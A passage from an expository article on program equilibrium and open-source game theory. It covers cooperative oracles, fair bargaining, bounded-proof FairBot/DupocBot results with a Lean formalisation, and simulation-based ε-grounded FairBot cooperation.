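With infinitely many players, there may be no first group. The post describes an endless line of players, one for each whole number, positive or negative. Each wants to output a high probability but must output half of the previous player's, unless that is 0, in which case any probability is allowed. Either everyone outputs 0, or there is a first player with a positive probability, after whom the probabilities keep halving. In both cases, an earlier player at 0 can be raised to 1, and the halving restarted from there, without lowering the probability of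 anyone further back. Every outcome can therefore be improved.

Garrabrant's group accepted a weaker condition, under which an outcome need only be a limit of stratified optima for each player. Such an outcome always exists. In the endless line, that outcome has everyone output 0, the worst possible result for all of them. The group thought this was the most one could hope for, since outcomes arbitrarily close to it can't be improved for a given player, and players who use an oracle respond to probabilities more or less continuously.

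A 2018 continuation extended these results from single games to reflective oracles themselves. It stated that some reflective oracle is almost optimal, in this weaker sense, for every player, and fully optimal for every finite group of players that doesn't depend on an endless chain of others. That covers nearly all the games that game theorists study. The proofs were long, and the post only sketched the first.

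A second theorem guarantees that every Pareto optimal point among a finite game's consistent outcomes has a cooperative oracle that produces it. The theorem applies only if each program's behaviour changes continuously with the others' probabilities. A best reply in Matching Pennies doesn't meet this condition, because it jumps between heads and tails as the opponent's probability of playing heads passes ½.

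The condition is hard to remove. Suppose Bob's program has three possible moves and asks the oracle whether a fair coin lands heads with probability above ½. The oracle may return 1 with any probability x. If it returns 0, the program makes the third move. If it returns 1, the program asks again, then makes the first move on a 1 and the second on a 0. The three moves then have probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x. Setting x to ½ gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and setting it to 1 gives (1, 0, 0), but no value of x gives the point halfway between them, (0.625, 0.125, 0.25). The set of the program's possible responses is therefore not convex, so it doesn't meet the requirements of Kakutani's theorem.

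### Disputes over the definition

A reader of the 2018 post objected that escaping the jailer requires counting more changes as improvements, so that fewer outcomes are optimal. To the reader, the third condition of the stratified definition seemed to make improvements harder to find, because it requires some players to be completely unaffected. The reader argued that the second and third conditions together ensure that no player is made worse off, so every stratified improvement is also an ordinary one, and suggested dropping the third condition. The reply was that the definition does count some changes as improvements that ordinary Pareto optimality would not.

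The reply is correct for the definition as Garrabrant's group first gave it, because neither condition protects someone who, like the jailer, depends on Ann without her depending on him. The 2018 post had introduced its symbol for dependence the wrong way round, which probably added to the confusion. The weaker condition for infinite games is useful, though the reader thought it pointless because an empty set of optima has no limits. Each player in the endless line has a non-empty set of optimal oracles. No oracle is in all of these sets, but one is a limit of every one of them.

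A comment on the *Cooperative Oracles* post about stratified optima raised another objection, which has no good answer yet. Suppose the jailer must give a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰ to either Ann or Bob and may choose which. He is no longer an onlooker, because their payoffs now depend on him, and if everyone's payoffs still sum to zero, any outcome with p = q is optimal again. Intuitively, Ann and Bob should still ignore him. The reply to the comment agreed and added that the group had not worked out how to handle the problem. Garrabrant had already called the notion of dependence clunky, because it is based only on which programs refer to which, and not on how much difference they make.

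### Bargaining without rewarding extortion

In most games, players disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating as well as whether to cooperate. In the Ultimatum Game, Ann proposes how to split $100 with Bob, and he accepts or rejects. If he rejects, both get nothing. Someone who considers only the money offered accepts any positive amount, so Ann can keep $99. Bob could instead submit a program that rejects anything below $90. If Ann's program offers him $90, it rewards him for the threat. If hers never offers more than $10, they both get nothing.

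Garrabrant's group built on an idea from Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent should accept less than it considers fair only if the opponent also ends up with less than the fair amount. Suppose Bob thinks that an equal split is fair and Ann offers him x dollars, where x is below 50. The 2018 continuation has him reject with probability

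y(50 − x)/(100 − x), for some y between 1 and 2.

Ann's expected share is (100 − x) − y(50 − x). If y is 1, this comes to $50 whatever she offers, and if y is higher, she does best by offering exactly $50.

Suppose Ann believes that 60/40 is fair and offers $40. With y = 1, Bob rejects with probability 10/60, or one sixth. Ann expects ⅚ of $60, which is $50, and Bob expects ⅚ of $40, which is $33⅓. Their disagreement costs them $16⅔ between them. If Bob had refused every offer below $50, it would have cost them the whole $100. Ann also gets no more than she would from an equal split, so she has no reason to pretend that she thinks 60/40 is fair.

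*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* applies the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player thinks it fair to cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, which differ slightly from the post's, this would give the player 2.1 and the other 1.7. For each unit the player gets below 2.1, it requires the other to get at least 0.1 below 1.7. In the best outcome that both accept, each cooperates with probability about 0.83 and gets about 1.66. If both had thought it fair for each to always cooperate, each would have got 2.

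Garrabrant liked that this approach turns a problem for the group into one for each individual. Each player specifies what they consider fair to them, and the oracle does the rest. The approach doesn't settle what a player should consider fair, and stricter demands lead to more failed deals while weaker ones allow more exploitation. The 2018 post suggested the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the players' gains, but its author knew of no algorithm that would arrive at it naturally.

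The same approach works for Chicken. Say that a player who swerves always gets 2, and a player who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves and 0 otherwise. In the usual mixed equilibrium, each player swerves with probability ⅔ and gets 2 on average. The 2018 post proposed a program that goes straight as often as its opponent does, except that it always goes straight if the opponent swerves with a probability above ⅚. Under a cooperative oracle, two such programs swerve with probability ⅚ and get an average of 25/12 each, or about 2.08. If an opponent commits to going straight, the program goes straight too and they crash, which gives opponents a reason not to make that commitment.

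### An opponent who cooperates slightly less

Suppose only Ann submits the program that cooperates with exactly the probability it predicts. Bob's program cooperates with a probability 0.01 lower than the one it predicts for hers, or defects if that would be below zero. If Ann's program cooperated with certainty, Bob's would cooperate with probability 0.99. Ann's would then have to cooperate with probability 0.99 too, which would lower Bob's to 0.98, and so on. The only consistent outcome is for both to defect, so every reflective oracle must make them defect, even one that favours cooperation.

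The 2018 post defended this result by arguing that a program which tolerates even mild exploitation gives its opponents a reason to exploit it. Bob loses 2 by lowering his probability by 0.01, so he has a strong incentive not to. But if he did it by mistake, or couldn't match her probability exactly, both players would lose everything over a difference of 0.01.

NicerBot is more forgiving. If Ann plays NicerBot and adds 0.02 while Bob subtracts 0.01, she cooperates with certainty and he cooperates with probability 0.99. He gets 2.01 and she gets 3 · 0.99 − 1 = 1.97. If Bob subtracts more than 0.02, he defects and Ann cooperates with probability 0.02. So ε, which is 0.02 here, is both the largest shortfall NicerBot tolerates and the most it loses to a defector.

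### Whether the oracle imposes cooperation

A cooperative oracle clearly seems to impose cooperation. Two programs that copy each other's probability have the same code whether their players get 2 each or nothing, so the difference in payoff comes entirely from the oracle's selection rule, which neither player applies.

The rule may also have to favour one player over another. The 2018 post describes two friends who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers seeing a film and the other prefers playing a board game. Each consults the oracle and goes wherever the other is more likely to be. Both evenings are Pareto optimal, so two cooperative oracles can give different predictions, each leading to the evening that a different friend prefers. A similar problem arises when a player who only wants to cooperate no more than her opponent meets CooperateBot. Every value of p is then optimal,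 and the player may end up exploiting CooperateBot completely or not at all.

However, the oracle has much less power than an outsider who assigns players their moves. Garrabrant stresses that optimality only decides between fixed points. Each program still follows its own source code, and the oracle's answers about it have to be true. Causal agents still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual defection is their only fixed point. The oracle doesn't help Bob's program that subtracts 0.01 either. On this reading, cooperation comes from Ann's and Bob's willingness to match each other, and the oracle only stops an unlucky prediction from preventing it.

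The second reading is right about where the willingness comes from, but MIRI's researchers wanted each agent's own reasoning to lead to cooperation, and here that reasoning only narrows the result to a range of outcomes. NicerBot does better by that standard because it cooperates with itself whichever oracle someone else chose, but this makes it slightly exploitable.

*Distributed Cooperation*, a follow-up that formalised an idea already known at MIRI, moved the selection from the oracle to the players. It divides the possible outcomes into small cells. A player can rule out a cell by adopting a strategy that would never play its part there. Each player ranks the cells by their own utility, with one extra rule for ties: a cell that is better for somebody and worse for nobody ranks higher. The players then take turns of the following kind:

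1. A shared random number generator makes each player responsible for some of the cells that someone has already ruled out.
2. Each player adopts a strategy that rules out those cells, and may also rule out the remaining cells they like least.
3. They repeat this with new random assignments until one cell is left.

The post proves that the players never get permanently stuck. The last cell is Pareto optimal, judged by the cells' centres, because every player would rank any cell that improved on it higher, so no player could have ruled out the better cell first.

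This partly answers the charge of fiat, but the players still need the same random numbers and the same rules. A commenter regretted that the ranking needed the rule about ties, which seemed unlikely to follow from any general decision theory. The commenter also pointed out that a cell whose centre gives three players (2, 2, 3) might survive against one whose centre gives (100, 100, 2.9999999), even if the second cell contains a point that gives (100, 100, 3). Making the cells smaller doesn't remove this risk. The post's author agreed and settled for a weaker aim, an outcome that no alternative improves for every player by more than a small amount. This version would not need the rule about ties.

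Garrabrant had stopped writing the series because a co-author planned to turn it into a formal paper. When a reader asked years later whether the paper existed, he replied that he did not intend to return to the subject and pointed to the 2018 continuation. The commenter on *Distributed Cooperation* suggested going back to proofs, so that agents would play the elimination game by proving things about each other, as two FairBots do.

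## Proofs of limited length, 2016 to 2026

Nobody can run the original FairBot to the end, because its search has no limit. Against DefectBot, for example, it never runs out of proofs to check, so it never reaches the instruction to defect. The theorems about FairBot describe what it would do if it could finish an infinite search.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) introduces FairBot_k, a program that looks only for proofs of at most k symbols. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Only finitely many strings are that short, so the program can check them all and stop. Critch counts symbols instead of lines because a proof with few lines can still be too long to fit on any computer.

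The limit matters even against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. No proof of this fits into 10 symbols, so FairBot_10 defects. With a limit of a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, FairBot would find a proof and cooperate.

Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other once k is large enough, though this is harder to see. Each needs a proof that the other will find a proof, which seems to require a proof about a proof about a proof, and so on. Such a regress would not fit into k symbols, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

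### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Let S be a proof system such as Peano Arithmetic, and write □_k φ for "φ has a proof in S of at most k symbols". Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of FairBot_k cooperate". Critch's theorem, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019, is then:

**If S proves that □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold k̂ such that S proves p(k) for every k above k̂.**

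It holds under these conditions:

- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- S allows abbreviations within a proof.
- If a statement has a proof of n symbols, S can prove that it has one, using at most E(n) symbols.
- The function f is computable, and f(k) grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c.

For two copies of FairBot_k, f(k) = k. The last condition then holds for any polynomial E, because any power of log k grows more slowly than k.

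The proof follows the classical proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of proof lengths. It uses two functions, g and h, chosen so that g(k) grows faster than log k, h(k) faster than E(g(k)), and f(k) faster than h(k). The usual self-reference trick gives a statement ψ(k) equivalent to □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k).

1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
2. Then S can prove, in at most h(k) symbols, that ψ(k) has such a proof.
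3. By the definition of ψ, these two proofs combine into a proof of p(k). Its length is g(k) + h(k) plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f(k) once k is large.
4. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is true.
5. Lines 1 to 4 establish □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k. This is what ψ(k) amounts to, so S has now proved ψ(k) for all large k at once, in some fixed number of symbols.
6. To turn this into a proof of ψ(k) for one particular k, one only has to substitute that k, which adds roughly log k symbols. The total is less than g(k) once k is large.
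7. So the supposition in line 1 is true for all large k, and therefore p(k) is too.

A limited search can succeed because a single general proof covers every large k (line 6). Raising k from a million to a trillion makes it only about 20 binary digits longer to write, while the length allowed for the proof grows a millionfold.

If there is a proof of at most k symbols that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate, each copy finds it and cooperates. This follows from the code, so S proves □_k p(k) → p(k) for every k. By the theorem, the two copies therefore cooperate when k is large enough.

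### Different programs with different limits

The two programs can be different. Critch calls a program A_k "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever some proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols shows that its opponent will cooperate with it, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs A and B have a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above r.

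The extra allowance G(ℓ) is needed because the two limits may be very different. Suppose Bob's limit is 10,000 symbols and Ann's is a number with 20,000 binary digits. A proof about Ann's program has to include her limit, so it can't fit into 10,000 symbols, and Bob's program would defect however cooperative hers was. Since Ann's code contains her limit, an allowance that grows with the length of her code makes room for it. If E(n) is proportional to n, as Critch expected for realistic proof systems, the allowance only has to grow slightly faster than ℓ.

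### DupocBot and CupodBot

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) renamed FairBot_k as DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compared it with CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CupodBot defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise.

For large k, two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect, just as their counterparts with unlimited proofs do. This is surprising because CupodBot looks nicer. It defects only after proving that its opponent will defect, so it never exploits anyone, while DupocBot defects by default. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome of the DupocBot match, with five minutes for discussion in small groups. About 95% predicted defection.

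DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify that the other program will cooperate. Suppose Ann's program always cooperates, but its code is so tangled that every proof of this is longer than k symbols. Bob's DupocBot then defects, and Ann gets −1. Ann therefore has a reason to write code that others can check easily.

The result also extends to programs that toss coins. Suppose each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k both searches succeed, so the probability that both programs cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 if q is 0.95. This is consistent with Demski's point that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic belief, because the programs still rely on proofs, and only the statements they prove involve probability.

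Two further programs look for proofs of a conditional. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") cooperates if it can prove that, if it cooperates, its opponent will too. For large k, it cooperates with itself and with DupocBot. DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection"), which is meant to prevent exploitation, defects if it can prove that, if it cooperates, its opponent will defect.

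Critch and colleagues posed ten open problems. Three were to determine the outcome of a match: DupocBot against CupodBot, CupodBot against CIMCIC, and DupocBot against DIMCID. A fourth was whether PrudentBot has a version with limited proofs. Three concerning the logic were to find a proof of Löb's theorem that refers directly to itself instead of to a contrived sentence, a provability logic that keeps track of proof lengths, and a version of the Haskell program for modal agents that reports the proof lengths needed.

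Another problem was to find out when a population containing DupocBots would evolve to reward verifiable cooperation. A further problem was to design a program for a game with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. The program has to aim for mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, and encroach only if both fail.

The remaining practical question was whether two DupocBots could finish and cooperate on an ordinary computer. Trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with k. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second.

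### Exchanging the two actions

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates, but they saw a gap in the symmetry argument for this outcome. The argument is that the two programs ought to take opposite actions, because each is the other with C and D exchanged, and that DupocBot must be the one that defects, because nobody can exploit it. The gap is that the exchange does not extend to the search for proofs. If the proof system represents C by 0 and D by 1, for example, a statement about C and the matching statement about D concern different numbers, and one may have a shorter proof than the other.

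Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, closed the gap in November 2026 with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its language is that of arithmetic with two extra symbols, c_C and c_D, for the actions. Its axioms are those of Peano Arithmetic together with

(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0),

and the same axiom with c_C and c_D exchanged. The axioms imply that one action is 0 and the other is 1, but leave open which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and every symbol counts as one. From here on, S stands for this system.

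The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any proof in S of at most k symbols and exchange c_C and c_D throughout. Every logical step remains valid, because the rules of logic are the same for all constants. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic contain neither symbol, so they don't change. The axiom about actions turns into its exchanged version, which is also an axiom. The number of symbols stays the same. So a statement has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when the exchanged statement does.
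2. Now exchange C and D everywhere in a program's code, including in the statement it tries to prove. DupocBot becomes CupodBot, and CupodBot becomes DupocBot.
3. By line 1, the original program and the exchanged one either both find their proofs or both fail. They therefore follow matching branches of their code and take opposite actions. So if one exchanges both programs in a match, both moves are exchanged too.
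4. Let a be DupocBot's move against CupodBot, and b CupodBot's move against DupocBot. Exchange both programs. By line 3, the program that is now CupodBot plays the opposite of a against the program that is now DupocBot. But this is the same match as before, in which CupodBot plays b. So b is the opposite of a.
5. One of the two therefore cooperates and the other defects. The one that cooperates can't be DupocBot, which is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

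Line 3 has a difficulty that is easy to miss. A statement of arithmetic can refer to a program only by its Gödel number, and exchanging c_C and c_D doesn't change an ordinary number. The exchange would therefore turn "DupocBot plays C" into "DupocBot plays D", but the argument requires "CupodBot plays D".

Duclaux and colleagues therefore give programs names that contain the action symbols. Let n be the smaller of the Gödel numbers of DupocBot and CupodBot, and let reval(u, w, n) be the Gödel number of the program obtained from program n by replacing action 0 with u and action 1 with w. One of the two programs then has the name reval(c_C, c_D, n) and the other reval(c_D, c_C, n). Exchanging c_C and c_D turns each name into the other.

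This result holds for every k, whereas Critch's theorem applies only to large k. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. Both programs search for proofs of true statements, but the searches fail because neither CupodBot's cooperation nor DupocBot's defection has a proof of k symbols or fewer.

The theorem is about a system designed to be symmetrical, so it doesn't strictly exclude other outcomes in other systems. Both programs would cooperate only if DupocBot found a short proof that CupodBot's search fails, and both would defect only if CupodBot found a short proof that DupocBot's search fails. It would be surprising if a different numbering of the two actions made either proof possible.

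### A program that can only defect

The same paper corrects a mistake from 2022. Critch and colleagues had set DIMCID's match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and given mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. A proof that DIMCID defects would show that the first half of this conditional is false, so a few more symbols would turn it into a proof of the whole conditional. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make DIMCID defect, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so it also applies to DIMCID's match against DupocBot, in which both defect.

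The mistake is easy to make because readers naturally take DIMCID's condition as a claim about what would happen if DIMCID cooperated. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of logical counterfactuals for such claims, and the "if … then" of ordinary logic does not provide one.

### Proofs checked in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues checked all their results in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a small trusted program can verify. They report that A. M. Berns had already formalised the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues in Lean, but with no limit on proof length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, dealt with limited proof searches. It covered all 45 pairings of nine programs, with proofs written by hand. A system of AI agents then proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again on its own.

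The November formalisation is much larger, with about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code over about two months. About 96,000 of the lines establish a single condition of the bounded theorem, which concerns the length E(n) needed to prove that a proof exists. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this length is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues proved that in S it is at most a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough to meet the condition. Cooperation between two DupocBots in S therefore no longer depends on an assumption about the proof system.

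Lean checks proofs of what the programs would do if they ran. It doesn't run them, because checking every string of up to k symbols would take far too long. The formalisation settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs, counting each program against itself.

### Equilibria among eight programs

With these outcomes, Duclaux and colleagues could work out the equilibria of a game in which Ann and Bob each choose one of eight programs, with the payoffs in the table at the start. Four of the programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four run their opponent against simple programs and respond to what it does. For example, TitForTatBot does whatever its opponent does against CooperateBot, and OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

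The players may also choose at random. This allows infinitely many equilibria, but 21 of them are corner points from which one can build all the others as mixtures. They fall into three groups:

| What happens | Corner points | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| **Both always cooperate** | 16 | 2 |
| **Both cooperate with probability 11/18** | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Both always defect** | 4 | 0 |

DupocBot is the only program that every fully cooperative equilibrium needs, and each player must choose it with probability at least 1/9. Suppose Bob chooses CooperateBot with probability ⅔ and DupocBot with probability ⅓. If Ann submits DefectBot, she gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, for an average of 2, which is the same as she gets by cooperating. If Bob chose DupocBot less often and CooperateBot more often, she would gain by defecting. Bob can choose DupocBot less often if he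 sometimes chooses TitForTatBot, which also defects against DefectBot. He can't rely on TitForTatBot alone, because OBot exploits it.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations of the eight programs reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. This bears on the 2022 question about evolution, though the answer depends somewhat on which programs are present. They later added DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except an exact copy of DupocBot, and a similar program aimed at CupodBot. With both present, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

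### Proving that a search fails

The nine pairings are all unsettled for the same reason. In each, one program takes its action only because its search fails, and the other would need a short proof of that failure.

When a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing, S cannot always prove the resulting action in k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a self-defeating program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against AntiBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

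1. Suppose such a proof exists. AntiBot finds it and cooperates. But S proves only true statements, so AntiBot defects. This is a contradiction.
2. So no such proof exists. AntiBot's search fails, and it defects.
3. "AntiBot defects against AntiBot" is therefore true, but it has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

A longer proof does exist, since S can check every string of up to k symbols and confirm that none is the proof AntiBot searches for. So a proof that a search fails may have to be longer than the search's own length limit.

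This matters when DupocBot meets CupodTrollBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's and cooperates otherwise. DupocBot's code is different, so CupodTrollBot finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot, however, needs a proof that CupodTrollBot's search will fail. S can quickly prove that DupocBot's code differs from CupodBot's. To conclude that there is no proof that they are the same, S would also have to rule out proving both that they differ and that they are the same, at least in proofs of about k symbols.

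Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem implies that S can't prove that Con(n) holds for every n. S can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every string of at most n symbols, but that proof is far longer than n symbols. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work of 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that every proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is still an open question whether about n symbols are enough.

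They prove that if DupocBot finds the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot, then S can prove its own consistency up to nearly k symbols in only slightly more than k symbols. Both programs cooperate if DupocBot finds the proof. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 3. In CupodBot's match against CIMCIC, one of the 2022 problems, the answers to two questions of this kind determine whether both cooperate, both defect, or only CupodBot cooperates.

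PrudentBot has the same problem. The original version checks in the stronger system PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a version that makes both checks in S with the limit k. This answers the 2022 question of whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. For large k, it exploits CooperateBot, as intended. But its second check on DupocBot, or on its own copy, requires a proof that a search fails. If no such proof is short enough, it defects against both.

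A much larger proof-length limit for the second check should help, just as PA+1 helped the original. But opponents that search for proofs up to the same limit would then cause the same problem that FairBots with stronger proof systems did before.

Whether PrudentBot and DupocBot cooperate could also change the equilibria. Suppose again that Bob chooses CooperateBot with probability ⅔ and DupocBot with probability ⅓, and that Ann may now submit PrudentBot. With PrudentBot, she gets 3 against CooperateBot. If PrudentBot and DupocBot cooperate, her average is ⅔ · 3 + ⅓ · 2 = 8/3, so she prefers PrudentBot, and Bob's mixture is no longer part of an equilibrium. If they defect against each other, her average is 2, and she gains nothing by switching.

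Duclaux and colleagues report the equilibria for the eight programs assuming that the searches in doubt fail. They then repeat the calculation under the opposite assumption. The fully cooperative equilibria remain the same, two partly cooperative ones appear, and 959 of 1,000 simulated populations reach full cooperation.

### How large the limit has to be

Two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough, but nobody has worked out how large k must be. The proof for S doesn't give a figure because it relies partly on a theorem that shows that certain proofs exist but not how long they are.

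Levine posed an open problem about proof length in September 2026. Suppose a system S proves, in k symbols, that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, S also proves P. Levine asks for the smallest bound on the length of the shortest proof of P that depends only on k and the length of P. Even a polynomial bound for one standard system, with explicit constants, would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

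Levine proposes first finding the threshold for two copies of FairBot_k in a specific system. This means establishing what Levine calls the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, then using a repaired version of the argument for cooperation. Internal domination seems to concern line 3 of the proof of the bounded theorem. Critch chooses f so that f(k) eventually exceeds the length of the combined proof. But line 3 belongs to a proof inside S, so this inequality must be provable in S as well as true, and no such system can prove every true statement about how fast computable functions grow.

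The gap seems harmless for FairBot_k, because f(k) is just k and g and h can be simple functions. The Lean proof also confirms the conclusion for the system of Duclaux and colleagues, so any repair would change how generally the theorem holds and its threshold, but not whether bounded programs can cooperate by proof.

Levine also suggests writing a bounded proof search in a weak system for two specific programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate, which needs no new theory. Repeating the experiment with longer programs would give a first indication of whether this k grows only polynomially with the length of their code.

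## Simulating the opponent and stopping at random, 2019 to 2026

A proof search works only against programs that are easy to prove things about. Running the opponent's program needs no proofs, but two programs that run each other never finish. Oesterheld broke this loop with a biased coin. His ε-grounded FairBot has two instructions:

1. With some small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
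2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's own code and copy its move.

The grounded FairBot cooperates exactly as often as the variant of NicerBot that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the probability it predicts for its opponent. NicerBot needed a reflective oracle to make its prediction, but the grounded FairBot can run on an ordinary computer.

### Why two of them stop and cooperate

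Suppose Ann and Bob both submit this program. Ann's program runs Bob's, which runs Ann's, and so on, but each new program has a probability ε of stopping at once. The probability of at least n nested simulations is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of simulations is

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε,

which is just under 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, there are 99 simulations on average, and fewer than 1% of runs go past 500.

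The chain can end only when some program follows the first instruction and cooperates. The program running it copies this move, and so does every program further up the chain. Ann and Bob therefore both cooperate with certainty, however long their chains are. If the first instruction were "defect" instead, both would defect with certainty. As with FairBot, the programmer has to choose cooperation as the starting point.

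Ann and Bob don't have to agree on ε. Bob's could even be zero, because Ann's program would still break the loop.

### What a defector gains

Suppose Ann submits the grounded FairBot and Bob submits a program that cooperates against it with probability q. Bob's expected payoff is 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q, the same as against the NicerBot variant. If ε is below ⅔, his best choice is to always cooperate. If ε is ⅔, he gets 2 whatever he does, and if it is above ⅔, his best choice is to always defect. Two grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium whenever ε is above 0 and at most ⅔.

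A program that always defects gets 3ε against Ann's, and Ann gets −ε. Breaking the loop this way causes that loss because a program that stops at random does so without checking what its opponent would do. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chains of simulations longer. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the defector's gain from 0.03 to 0.003 and raises the average number of simulations from 99 to 999.

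Tit for Tat has a similar weakness in repeated games, because it cooperates in the first round before it has observed any of the opponent's moves. Oesterheld turned this similarity into a general method for two-player games. The method converts a repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program. With probability ε, the program makes the strategy's opening move. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and responds to the result as the strategy would. The program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy. But it gets only one simulated move, so the method can't handle a strategy such as grim trigger, which defects forever if the opponent has ever defected.

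### The folk theorem for program games

Tennenholtz had already shown which outcomes programs can sustain if they compare each other's text. His result uses a player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff that the other players can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 0, because Ann can always defect. A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it with some set of strategies, each randomising independently. The folk theorem for program games is then:

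**A combination of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and gives every player at least their minimax payoff.**

To sustain such an outcome, every player submits a program that plays its part if all the programs' texts match and otherwise punishes whoever submitted something different. Oesterheld gave Filan an example in which Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, Ann gets 3 · 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and Bob gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If Ann submitted any other program, Bob's would always defect and she would get at most 0.

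Game theorists often regard such theorems as good news, but Oesterheld told Filan he had very mixed feelings, because the theorem allows many outcomes that are bad for nearly everyone. Having more equilibria also makes it harder for players to settle on the same one.

### Three players and a shared list of random numbers

Tennenholtz's programs punish an opponent whose source code differs from their own by even a space. Cooper and colleagues asked whether programs that only simulate each other could sustain the same outcomes without this weakness.

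The grounded FairBot can run forever even with only three players. If each program runs both of its opponents with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. This is more than 1 when ε is below ½, so simulations multiply faster than they stop. The probability that they all eventually stop is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% if ε is 0.01.

Running one opponent chosen at random avoids the explosion. In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, copying that opponent's move is enough to sustain cooperation when ε is at most ⅓. But running only one opponent fails if the players need to know who defected first. In one of the paper's examples, Bob and Carol can each either give all three players 3 or keep 8, and Ann can punish one of them by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. If Ann runs only Bob's program and it defects, she doesn't know whom to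 punish. Bob may be exploiting the others, or he may be punishing Carol because his own simulation showed her defecting.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program follows these steps:

1. Count the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, make an opening move.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including this one, on the list with its first number removed, then with its first two removed, and so on up to the first T.
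4. Treat the results as T past rounds of a repeated game, and reply to them.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.004. Then T is 2. With two numbers removed, the list begins with 0.004, so T is 0 for every simulated program, and each makes its opening move. These moves are round one. With one number removed, T is 1, so the simulated programs reply to round one, and their replies are round two. The real move is round three.

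Every simulation has a smaller T than the program that started it, so the process must stop. A simulated program has no access to the numbers already removed, so it cannot detect that it is in a simulation. Many simulations repeat the same calculation, and for small ε the average running time is infinite even though every run stops. If the programs store and reuse their results, the average becomes finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

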